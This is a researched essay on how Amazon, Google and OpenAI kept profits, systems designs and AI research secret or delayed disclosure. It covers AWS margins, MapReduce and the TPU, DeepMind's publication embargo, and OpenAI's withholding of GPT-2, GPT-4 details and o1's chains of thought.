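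Bezos went further in September 2018, in an interview at the Economic Club of Washington. He said AWS had faced no like-minded competition for seven years, which he called "the greatest piece of business luck in the history of business." He said a lucky inventor gets two years without competition. The bookseller Barnes & Noble had opened its online shop two years after Amazon's and launched an e-reader two years after the Kindle, and Google had released a rival to the Echo speaker two years after Amazon introduced it.

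Neither man gave the hidden results as a cause. Bezos thought several causes had combined, but he named only one, that the big business-software companies did not see Amazon as a credible rival. But GeekWire, drawing on Brad Stone's history *The Everything Store*, recounts that he told a major shareholder he wanted to avoid "Steve Jobs' mistake" of pricing the iPhone so high that its profits attracted a crowd of competitors. Bezos therefore priced AWS low, even if that meant losing money at first.

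The best case for the secrecy rests on this theory. If high margins attract rivals, a firm can deter them by earning low margins or appearing to. Amazon publicised its low prices, boasting in January 2013 that it had cut them 24 times since 2006, but it did not disclose how much profit remained. By early 2014 AWS was making a profit of 23 cents on every dollar of revenue, while at least some well-informed outsiders thought it was losing money. A competitor that shared their view would have had less reason to build its own data centres.

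### When Microsoft and Google arrived

The length of the head start depends on what counts as competition. This table uses GeekWire's dates for the rival products and Greene's for the price war.

| Date | Event | Time since EC2 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Google launches App Engine, a service for running applications | About 2 years |
| October 2008 | Microsoft unveils its cloud platform, Azure | 2 years 2 months |
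| 2010 | Azure becomes generally available | About 4 years |
| 2012 | Google introduces Compute Engine, its first direct rival to EC2 | About 6 years |
| Spring 2014 | Microsoft, Google and Cisco start a price war | Over 7 years |
| April 2015 | Amazon publishes AWS's results | 8 years 8 months |

Rao dates the commercial debuts later, to 2012 for Microsoft and 2013 for Google. Fortune (2015) likewise said that the two had arrived as very large rivals within the previous three years. The dates probably differ because the sources counted different products. Azure at first gave programmers a platform for building applications, as App Engine did, but AWS's customers wanted plain computers that they could set up as they liked. Microsoft took years to offer something comparable.

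The later dates support the claim of six or seven years, but by the earlier dates both companies responded after about two years, the delay Bezos considered normal. Hiding profits mainly delays rivals in noticing an opportunity, and Microsoft had noticed this one by October 2008, when its chief software architect, Ray Ozzie, said at Azure's launch, "I'd like to tip my hat to Jeff Bezos and Amazon." Most of the seven years came afterwards, while the two companies worked out what to sell and built it.

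### Why rivals were slow

In the first years, Amazon had no impressive cloud results to hide. Dave Brown, who joined the EC2 team in 2007, told GeekWire that he had earlier asked friends there how much the service made. "Tens of dollars every single day," they said, and he wondered why they were wasting their time. Publishing such figures would have reassured Microsoft. In November 2006, Bezos told reporters that AWS could be a "financially attractive business", but Wall Street was sceptical.

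Anyone, including a competitor's engineers, could also open an account, test the service and read the price list. Competitors could see that start-ups liked it, and by 2012 the growth of the "Other" line was public too. But they could not learn from any of this whether the business was profitable.

Many people in the industry doubted that large companies would ever want AWS. Around 2008, Jassy asked John Rossman, a former Amazon executive then advising a health insurer, whether they would, and Rossman could hardly picture his client running on it. Microsoft was also distracted, as it was still recovering from the failure of Windows Vista and Bill Gates had just left his day-to-day role.

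Cloud computing also threatened established software companies' existing profits. These companies sold licences that customers paid for whether or not they used the software, while AWS charged only for use. Suppose a software company makes $70 of profit on a customer's $100 of licences. If it moves the customer to a rented service that brings in $60, it makes $10.20 of profit at AWS's 2015 margin of 17 percent. The move is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise have more than about an 85 percent chance of losing all of that customer's business to Amazon. At AWS's 2014 margin of 23 percent, the threshold is still about 80 percent. Learning AWS's true profits would therefore have done little to change this company's decision.

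This explanation fits Microsoft and the database company Oracle but not Google, which had no comparable licence business to protect. Google also had the money and engineers to compete, so it is the company most likely to have moved faster if it had known what AWS earned. But its managers may have thought advertising was a better use of their time.

Secrecy may have mattered more once the rivals had entered the market. A manager at Microsoft or Google who wanted billions of dollars for data centres in 2011 or 2012 could not point to AWS's profit margin, and might have had to answer colleagues who thought Amazon was losing money. But it is not clear that AWS was already making good profits then, because the earlier results that Amazon supplied in April 2015 went back only to 2013.

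If ignorance of AWS's profits had been holding competitors back, the disclosure in April 2015 should have brought heavier competition and thinner margins. Microsoft and Google kept expanding, but they had already been doing so, and AWS's margin rose to 35 percent by early 2022. Bezos's letter to Amazon shareholders for 2014 gave reasons to expect AWS's lead to last: customers who had learned its tools would not want to learn another set, programmers took their preference for AWS with them when they changed jobs, and a larger network could be cheaper to run. These advantages grew while AWS had few rivals, and they did not depend on keeping its profits secret.

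## Google's data-centre systems, used in secret and described later

The computing systems behind Google's search engine ran only inside Google's data centres, so outsiders could not test them as they could Amazon's cloud service. Google typically used a new system for a year or more before publishing a detailed description of it.

James Hamilton, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, wrote in a 2017 blog post, *Tensor Processing Unit*, that companies in the industry normally show only what they have replaced or are about to replace, and that he does the same. A competitor who copies the published design then ends up a generation behind. Google followed this practice closely with its first AI chip. It was less strict with its earlier software, and described systems that it went on using for years.

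### The file system and MapReduce

In the early 2000s Google stored and indexed more than 20 terabytes of web pages on large numbers of ordinary PCs, which were cheap but broke down. Google engineer Sanjay Ghemawat told Communications of the ACM that three of every 1,000 servers failed each day.

The Google File System cuts files into 64-megabyte blocks and spreads them across these machines. It typically keeps three copies of each block on different machines, so no data is lost if one machine fails. Ghemawat, Howard Gobioff and Shun-Tak Leung described the design in *The Google File System* in October 2003. By then Google had deployed it widely, and the largest installation held hundreds of terabytes on more than a thousand machines, so it had probably been running for some time.

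MapReduce processes the stored data. Dean and Ghemawat (2004) explained in *MapReduce* that a programmer writes only two short functions. To count how often each word appears on the web, the "map" function reads a page and outputs each word paired with the number 1. MapReduce groups the pairs for the same word, and the "reduce" function adds up the numbers. The software also divides the work among the machines and repeats whatever a broken machine leaves unfinished. In one test, Dean and Ghemawat killed 200 of 1,746 worker processes in the middle of a large sorting job, which took 933 seconds instead of 891.

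Dean and Ghemawat wrote the first version of MapReduce in February 2003 and presented the paper in December 2004, so Google had the system to itself for 22 months. By then MapReduce was central to the company. Google's programmers had written almost 900 programs for it and had used it to rebuild the system that indexes the web. The jobs that Dean and Ghemawat counted for August 2004 would have kept about 2,550 machines busy around the clock.

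### How outsiders built Hadoop

In 2002, Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella were working on Nutch, an open-source search engine. Cutting told Noyes (2014), in *How a little open source project came to dominate big data*, that they found it hard to imagine running a search engine on thousands of machines, as they suspected Google was doing. They had five machines at the time. According to InformationWeek's *Hadoop At 10*, they had to do many steps by hand and lost data whenever a machine failed.

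The 2003 paper solved much of their problem. They used it as a specification and spent most of 2004 writing their own version of the file system (BigDATAwire, 2015). After the MapReduce paper appeared, they took about another year to match MapReduce. Cutting joined Yahoo in January 2006, and the combined software became Hadoop. BigDATAwire's *Happy Birthday, Hadoop* (2016) dates Yahoo's first working Hadoop cluster to 28 January 2006.

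Yahoo therefore had a copy running about 13 months after the MapReduce paper, close to the typical copying time in Levin's survey. Google's lead was almost three years counting from its first version of MapReduce, and 22 months of that came from secrecy. The real lead was longer, because the early copy was far inferior to the original. Cutting said tens of Yahoo engineers worked on Hadoop for several more years before it was stable. Because they had the papers, they did not have to repeat Google's failed experiments, but they still had to write and debug the code.

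### What Google gained and lost by publishing

Publishing did little visible harm to Google's search business. Hadoop helped Yahoo process web pages but did not provide a method for ranking them, and Google kept its own method secret.

By 2014 more than half of the 50 largest American companies used Hadoop, according to its suppliers, and IBM, Microsoft and Oracle had adopted it. Google still ran MapReduce, the system Hadoop had copied, and the two were incompatible. The Next Platform's *A Decade Of Container Control At Google* (2016) argued that Google's habit of publishing papers without code had backfired, because everyone else could share the work of improving Hadoop while Google maintained its own software alone. Rickard, in *Diseconomies of Scale at Google*, adds that Google found it harder to hire people and had failed to make a business of its invention. Google now sells its cloud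 customers a service that runs Hadoop clusters, which it advertises in *What is Apache Hadoop?*

Complete secrecy would probably not have prevented this. Other companies also had growing amounts of data, and without the papers somebody would likely have built a different system later that was just as incompatible with Google's. Releasing the code along with the idea might have made Google's version the standard. The gains from publishing are harder to measure. Dean and Ghemawat won a major computing prize, and the papers made Google's engineering famous, which presumably helped the company recruit.

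Google changed its approach about ten years later. In 2014 it released Kubernetes, which assigns programs to machines in a data centre, and in 2015 it released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks. Dean recalls in *Jeffrey Dean*, his profile on Google's research site, that he argued for making TensorFlow public. Rickard writes that Google initially intended both releases to prevent another Hadoop. The Next Platform thought Google also hoped that companies using Kubernetes would become customers of its cloud.

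The people who wrote Kubernetes had also built Borg, the system that does the same job inside Google. Dean's slides, published by SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, state that Google had used Borg since 2004 and published it in 2015. The delay was far longer than for MapReduce. Google did not wait to replace Borg before describing it, and Borg was still running its data centres at the time. But Google had already given outsiders Kubernetes, which it wanted them to use instead. High Scalability's *Paper* pointed out that this time the code had come out well before the paper.

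### A chip for neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights. Running a trained network, which engineers call inference, is mostly multiplying inputs by these weights and adding up the results. The Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designed for this arithmetic.

*An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) explains why the chip is fast. Neural networks can often use 8-bit integers, which take much less circuitry to multiply than the more precise numbers processors normally use. Google could therefore fit 65,536 small multipliers on one chip, in a 256-by-256 grid. Numbers pass directly from one multiplier to the next, which saves the energy of repeatedly fetching them from memory. Each multiplier can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and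 the chip runs at 700 million cycles a second, so its peak speed is about 92 trillion operations a second.

Google considered special chips as early as 2006. Jouppi, Young and colleagues write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that it decided against them because the few suitable programs could run almost free on spare capacity. Google changed its mind in 2013, after forecasting that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech-recognition networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. It set out to build a chip ten times as cost-effective as graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers used. The team designed, tested and installed the chip in 15 months, although such projects usually take several years. Jouppi, who led the work, remembered that he was still hiring the team while it was building the chip.

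Google began using the TPU in 2015 without telling the public. The first public hint came that October, when outsiders noticed that Google was recruiting chip designers, as SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet has developed a custom chip for running machine learning algorithms* (2016) reported. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a widely watched match. The public learned only two months later that AlphaGo had been running on TPUs.

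Google announced the TPU on 18 May 2016. In *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, Jouppi (2016) called it a "stealthy project" and wrote that Google had been running the chips for "more than a year". He gave a rough idea of their performance but few technical details. Urs Hölzle, Google's head of infrastructure, promised a paper for that autumn, and Google released it on 5 April 2017.

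| System | First version or use | Public description | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapReduce | February 2003 | December 2004 | 22 months |
| Borg | 2004 | April 2015 | About 11 years |
| TPU (existence) | Early 2015 | May 2016 | More than a year |
| TPU (design) | Early 2015 | April 2017 | About 2 years |

By the time the paper came out, Google had a better chip almost ready. Feldman (2017), in *Google Reveals Technical Specs and Business Rationale for TPU Processor*, suspected that a second version might already be in use and joked that the public would find out in two years. Google presented the new chip six weeks later, in mid-May. Jouppi and colleagues had openly described the first chip's main weakness, slow memory, and estimated that faster memory would triple its speed. Disclosing this was less risky because a successor was about to appear.

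### What the paper measured

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two other processors Google was using in 2015, Intel's Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 graphics processor. On six programs representing 95 percent of the inference work in Google's data centres, they found that the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt.

| TPU's advantage | Over Haswell | Over K80 |
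|---|---|---|
| Speed, weighted by Google's actual use | 29 times | 15 times |
| Performance per watt, without the host server's power | 41 to 83 times | 25 to 29 times |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 17 to 34 times | 14 to 16 times |

The largest figures leave out the ordinary server that feeds each TPU its instructions. The TPU was 71 times as fast as Haswell on one program but no faster than the K80 on another. The comparison with Haswell also somewhat favoured the TPU, because Haswell used more precise arithmetic than necessary. When Jouppi and colleagues ran one program on Haswell with 8-bit numbers, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had improved as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have shrunk from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

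The K80 was also an old chip by 2017, and Feldman noted that Nvidia had designed it for scientific computing and for training networks rather than running them. Nvidia's newer P40 had a peak speed of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's, though it was rated at 250 watts against the TPU's 75. Some readers of The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture* dismissed the comparison as marketing. Jouppi and colleagues answered the objection in their paper, writing that the P40 did not exist in early 2015 and that Google would not install chips that lacked protection against memory errors. Their results are good evidence that Google was right to build the TPU, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead it still was in 2017.

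Jouppi and colleagues wrote that they could not publish prices "for business reasons" and used electricity consumption as a substitute for cost. Hamilton guessed from the published design that a TPU cost Google less than $50, while a K80 board had a list price of $5,000. Even if his guess was far off, a competitor's engineer could see from the paper that building such a chip was worth considering.

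### What rivals could have done with earlier notice

If Google had announced the TPU when it began using it in early 2015, a competitor that started at once and worked as fast as Google would have had its own chip by the middle of 2016. At the industry's usual pace, the competitor would have finished in about 2018. By waiting until May 2016 to announce the chip, Google delayed any competitor that depended on the news by a little over a year.

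News of the 2013 forecast could have been more valuable to competitors. A competitor that learned then how much computing neural networks would soon need could have finished a chip at about the same time as Google. But few companies could have acted on the news. According to TOP500 (2016), developing even a fairly simple chip costs tens of millions of dollars, an expense that only pays off for a company with an enormous amount of suitable work.

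The companies that could afford to invest in specialised hardware were already doing so. Amazon had bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs for $350 million, and Hamilton wrote in 2017 that AWS was installing hundreds of thousands of custom chips a year. Microsoft was running neural networks on chips that it could reconfigure for particular tasks. Nvidia was selling the P40 less than a year after Google's announcement, so it had almost certainly begun the design before it heard of the TPU. In November 2018, Amazon announced Inferentia, its own chip for running neural networks. The timing fits a response to Google, but the purchase of Annapurna suggests that Amazon might have built such a chip anyway.

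Secrecy therefore seems to have gained Google a year or so at most. Google benefited more from already running neural networks in search, translation and photo services used by huge numbers of people, because it faced the problem before most others did.

### Why Google disclosed the chip and began renting it out

The most convincing reason for the timing is Google's cloud business. In his 2016 announcement, Jouppi promised to make the technology available to customers, and Google could not attract them with a chip it kept secret. Fortune (2017) described Google as competing fiercely with Amazon, Microsoft and IBM and trying to stand out through AI. Secrecy was also less valuable after the recruiting leak, and AlphaGo's victory gave Google an impressive example to advertise.

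Google began renting TPUs to outside customers in February 2018. Customers could then time their own programs on the chips and compare the bill with the cost of using Nvidia's processors, so Google could no longer keep the chips' speed secret. But they used the chips over the internet, so they could not take one apart, and the rental price did not reveal what Google paid to make them. Google could also continue to use new versions internally before offering them to anyone else.

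TPUs have since become a serious alternative to Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia remained the dominant supplier in 2025. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic, which competes with Google in AI models, announced plans to use up to a million of them in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

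## Google's AI research, from open publication to delay

Google was far more open about its neural network research than about its data-centre systems. In 2017 it published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots, before its own translation service used it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google began to hold papers back, reportedly in part because it believed its research had helped OpenAI. Google's openness is probably not the reason it lost its lead.

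### How a transformer reads a sentence

To translate "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", a program has to work out what "bank" means. Uszkoreit (2017) used this example in *Transformer* to explain the network design of that name, which he had developed with seven co-authors. Earlier networks typically read one word at a time, so they reached "river" several steps after "bank". The more steps between two related words, the harder it is for such a network to learn the connection.

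A transformer compares "bank" directly with every other word. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), each word has three lists of 64 numbers, called its query, key and value. The network multiplies the query of "bank" by another word's key, number by number, then adds up the products and divides the total by 8, the square root of 64, to get that word's score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the words' values. If "river" gets a large weight, the network's new description of "bank" moves towards the riverside meaning. The network does this eight times in parallel, with different lists, in each of six layers.

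Chips that do many calculations at once can make these comparisons together, which speeds up training. Vaswani and colleagues trained their large model in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It translated English into French slightly better than the best earlier system they listed, and training it took about a fiftieth of the computing. Because so little computing was needed, many other laboratories could repeat the work as soon as they had read the paper.

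### Why Google published it, and what it gained

Google routinely published its research. Sergey Brin told a Stanford audience in December 2025 that he and Larry Page had come out of a doctoral programme and started a "fairly academic" company that invested in basic research from early on (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He also admitted that Google had not taken AI as seriously as it should have about eight years earlier. Google therefore probably did not think it was giving much away when it published the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues had mainly shown a better way to translate, and Google Translate was still using a different model at the end of August 2017. By then Google had also released code that let anyone train a transformer with a few commands. Uszkoreit wrote that his team would "look forward to seeing what the community can do with the Transformer".

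Publishing made Google's laboratories famous. Sifted reported that DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. This reputation attracted researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former DeepMind engineer who said that most people who joined before ChatGPT did so to be part of a research laboratory. According to the data firm Zeki, DeepMind made 49 percent of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. Google's pay and computers presumably also helped it recruit.

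Google could also learn from what outsiders did with the transformer, though it is hard to say how much it gained. OpenAI did the most important outside work, building its GPT models on the transformer and turning them into ChatGPT. Google learned from ChatGPT's popularity how much people wanted a chatbot, but by then OpenAI was ahead.

### The chatbot Google kept to itself

Google used the transformer in its own products well before ChatGPT. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, notes that in 2019 Google added BERT, a language model built on the transformer, to its search engine. BERT helped the search engine understand language, which was less risky than a chatbot writing answers that users had to trust. According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, Brin said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". The fear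 was reasonable for a company that people relied on for facts, while OpenAI had no search engine whose reputation a foolish answer could damage.

OpenAI released ChatGPT almost five and a half years after the transformer paper. Márquez writes that the release surprised Google and led it to declare a "code red", although Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* says that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later denied declaring one. Google had invented the transformer itself, so it was probably surprised by how valuable the invention proved to be when the public eagerly took to a chatbot that made mistakes.

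Google's quick response supports this reading. Google Research's *2023* dates the first launch of its chatbot, Bard, to February 2023, within about three months of ChatGPT. That is much shorter than the copying times in Levin's survey, so Google evidently had earlier work to build on. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported that Pichai expected the merger to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

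### Papers after products

Google had reviewed AI papers before ChatGPT, sometimes to protect its reputation. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin saw a draft paper on recommendation systems, which services such as YouTube use to choose what to show people. The draft raised "concerns" that these systems could promote disinformation and political polarization. Google told the authors to strike a positive tone, and the published version said instead that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

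Google reportedly restricted publication of its AI research in 2023 because of competition. The Washington Post, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change, reported that researchers could publish only after the company had a chance to use their findings in products. Fox Business, which summarised the report in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, asked Google for comment but printed no reply. Another summary, Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, names Jeff Dean as the person who introduced the policy. The policy put use before publication, much as Dean had done with MapReduce. Google also changed how it evaluated projects to turn papers into products sooner.

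### The six-month embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals to publish, and some papers were held back for six months. Nolan writes that this embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which produces text or images.

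The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, whom The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) does not name. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. The general account is probably right, since DeepMind defended the changes and did not deny them, but the details come from anonymous sources.

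The rules seem to have kept unfavorable results secret, as well as methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed poorly or that OpenAI's had weaknesses. Competitors could test Google's Gemini models themselves, so withholding poor results mostly hid them from customers and investors.

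A six-month embargo is short compared with how long Google waited to publish details of its data-centre systems. If Google had applied it to the transformer paper, the paper would have come out in December 2017, still almost five years before ChatGPT. Such an embargo is more useful for small improvements that rivals could adopt within weeks.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of Iris.ai, which makes AI software for science, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now release anything like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, so readily. But the reported embargo was on generative AI. Although Google DeepMind had become more selective about what it published, it listed several new papers in early 2025, including one on training models with 100 billion examples. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis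 Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described the same selectivity across the industry and said that it was slowing the exchange of ideas.

### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was also late to publish the safety test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, releasing them weeks after the model in spring 2025. Developers usually publish such results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases".

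The Transformer newsletter article *We need to know what's happening with AI* acknowledges the argument that this promise did not require Google to release the report at the same time as the model. Google may therefore have kept its word, but for weeks outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model at all or whether the model had dangerous abilities. When the report appeared in April, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune called it "meager" and "worrisome".

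Rivals could already use the model, so withholding the test results gave Google little protection against them. The delay most hurt users and officials who might have needed to prepare for the model's risks. Google may simply have been rushing to release the model.

### Departures and contracts in 2026

Google may have lost some researchers because of its stricter publication rules. In Zeki's data, DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent to 18.6 percent by 2025–26. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers worldwide for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki thought the publication rules might have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

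Google's limits on publication are unlikely to have been the main reason staff left DeepMind. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 14 percent went to OpenAI, which had also become more secretive, while 25 percent went to Anthropic and 21 percent to Meta. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

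These departures also limit what an embargo can protect. By the summer of 2023, all eight researchers behind the transformer had left Google or said they were leaving. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later returned to help lead Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. Dean left in August to found a company.

In October 2026 two former employees who had quit over Google's military work drew attention to another restriction, a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Sofia Liguori told the BBC that her contract included the ban, and Andreas Kirsch published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had dropped the lifetime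 restriction for new hires, but existing contracts remained unchanged.

British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, which covers public-interest reports of crimes, legal breaches or dangers to health and safety. One current employee said anonymously that an unenforceable clause could still intimidate people. Others wanted Google to remove it from existing contracts too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. A ban on criticism is hard to justify as protection from rivals, because a company can forbid former staff to reveal its methods without banning criticism.

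### Did openness cost Google its lead?

Google could have built a large chatbot and released it before OpenAI did, even after publishing the transformer paper. It had the method first, along with its own AI chips and an enormous collection of web pages for training language models. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025) makes the case against publishing on the grounds that Google shared the transformer with everyone and OpenAI used it. OpenAI did build on the paper, and would probably have taken longer without it.

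Brin instead blamed Google for investing too little in scaling up its computing and for being afraid to release a chatbot. He was speaking with hindsight and may have been reluctant to fault a culture of openness that he had helped create, but he was admitting a failure of management, which makes his account more credible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Google could have smashed his company if it had taken OpenAI seriously in 2023. If he is right, Google could still have won years after publishing the paper.

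If Google had kept the transformer secret for about a year, which is how long Mansfield's survey suggests the secret would have lasted, ChatGPT would have come out in about November 2023. Google would have gained from the extra year only by releasing a chatbot in that time, which it had not done in the previous five years. Other researchers were also trying to make language networks less dependent on reading word by word, so somebody else might have found a similar design.

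This comparison may understate how much openness hurt Google, because the transformer paper was one of many. Google Research has published several hundred AI studies since 2019, and OpenAI could read all of them. Keeping all its research secret from 2017 on might have delayed OpenAI by much more than a year, but it would also have made Google less attractive to the researchers who produced the work.

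Google's record since 2023 doesn't settle whether tighter publication rules helped it compete. By the end of 2025 Gemini was good enough to push OpenAI into a "code red" of its own, the writer Sebastian Mallaby said in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google had tightened its rules by then, but it had also merged its laboratories and concentrated on products, so the rules may have contributed little to the recovery. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Google was trying to catch up for the second time in four years. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, which three DeepMind engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritize AI coding.

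## What OpenAI has withheld since GPT-4

OpenAI, whose chatbot prompted Google to hold papers back, had originally promised to publish its own research. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, training data or training method, and in September 2024 it began hiding the reasoning its models write before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek still released a comparable reasoning model about four months after OpenAI's, and published the method for building it.

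### The founding promise and GPT-2

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) took this as a response to corporate laboratories, which also published papers but served commercial interests. The promise was fairly loose, since it encouraged publication without requiring it and did not mention giving away trained models.

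OpenAI first held back a model, GPT-2, in February 2019. It was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a coherent page of text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but kept back the full model, the training code and the data. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give others time to discuss the risks.

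Over the next nine months OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. A staged release works only if nobody leaks the model. Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

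By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of the groups had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, so OpenAI's delay in releasing its own may have kept such models out of general use for a few months. OpenAI found its conversations with the groups difficult, partly because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems.

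When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean the delay had given people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) also cites what OpenAI had learned about beneficial uses as a reason for releasing the larger versions.

OpenAI probably withheld GPT-2 mainly for safety reasons. It had no language product to protect, and competitors could learn how the model worked from its paper. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was selling access to its models and had taken billions of dollars from investors, mainly Microsoft.

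### Two reasons in one sentence

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages with its system card and mostly describes what GPT-4 can do, such as scoring in around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large models, it gave no further details about the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used in training, how the dataset was built, or the training method.

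OpenAI also limited what its graphs revealed. It had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, using the formula L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the amount of computing, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. But OpenAI did not publish the constants, and its graphs showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Competitors could learn that such forecasts work, which is useful when planning a large training run, but not how much computing GPT-4 had needed.

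OpenAI's commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are hard to tell apart because both call for hiding the same details from anyone able to train a large model. Someone with those details could build an equally powerful model and either sell it, which is the commercial concern, or do harm with it, which is the safety concern. Hiding the details did nothing to stop people misusing GPT-4 itself, which was available to paying customers.

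The two motives would lead to different decisions about what to tell people who are not competitors. A company worried only about dangerous copies could explain its methods in confidence to regulators or independent researchers. OpenAI said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. A company worried only about competitors would resist even confidential disclosure if it feared leaks, and would become less secretive once others had caught up.

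*OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, as saying that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details of GPT-4. Sutskever expected safety to matter more as models became capable of greater harm. He also said "Flat out, we were wrong" about OpenAI's founding policy of openness.

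A third reason may have been legal risk. Artists were suing the makers of image generators for training on their work without permission, and a company that describes its training data gives such plaintiffs evidence. Sutskever told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI hid it for much the same reason it hid the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material.

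Ben Schmidt, an executive at Nomic AI, told Vincent that outsiders needed to know about GPT-4's training data to judge where it would fail, just as they would want to know whether a self-driving car had been trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that wider study of models would help people develop safeguards, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. But researchers with access can find a fault and still may not learn what caused it. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but that individual companies should not make such decisions alone.

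### The hidden reasoning in o1

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. For example, if a train leaves at 2:40 and takes 95 minutes, a model working out the arrival time might write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 2:40 is 3:40, and that 35 minutes after that is 4:15. The model predicts each new word from everything written so far, so it can build on these steps instead of having to produce the answer in one go.

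OpenAI trained its o1 model to write long chains of thought by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. o1's performance improved with more training and with more time to think.

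OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) includes a few complete chains of thought as examples, but the company gave users of o1 only a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons for withholding the full chains were "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

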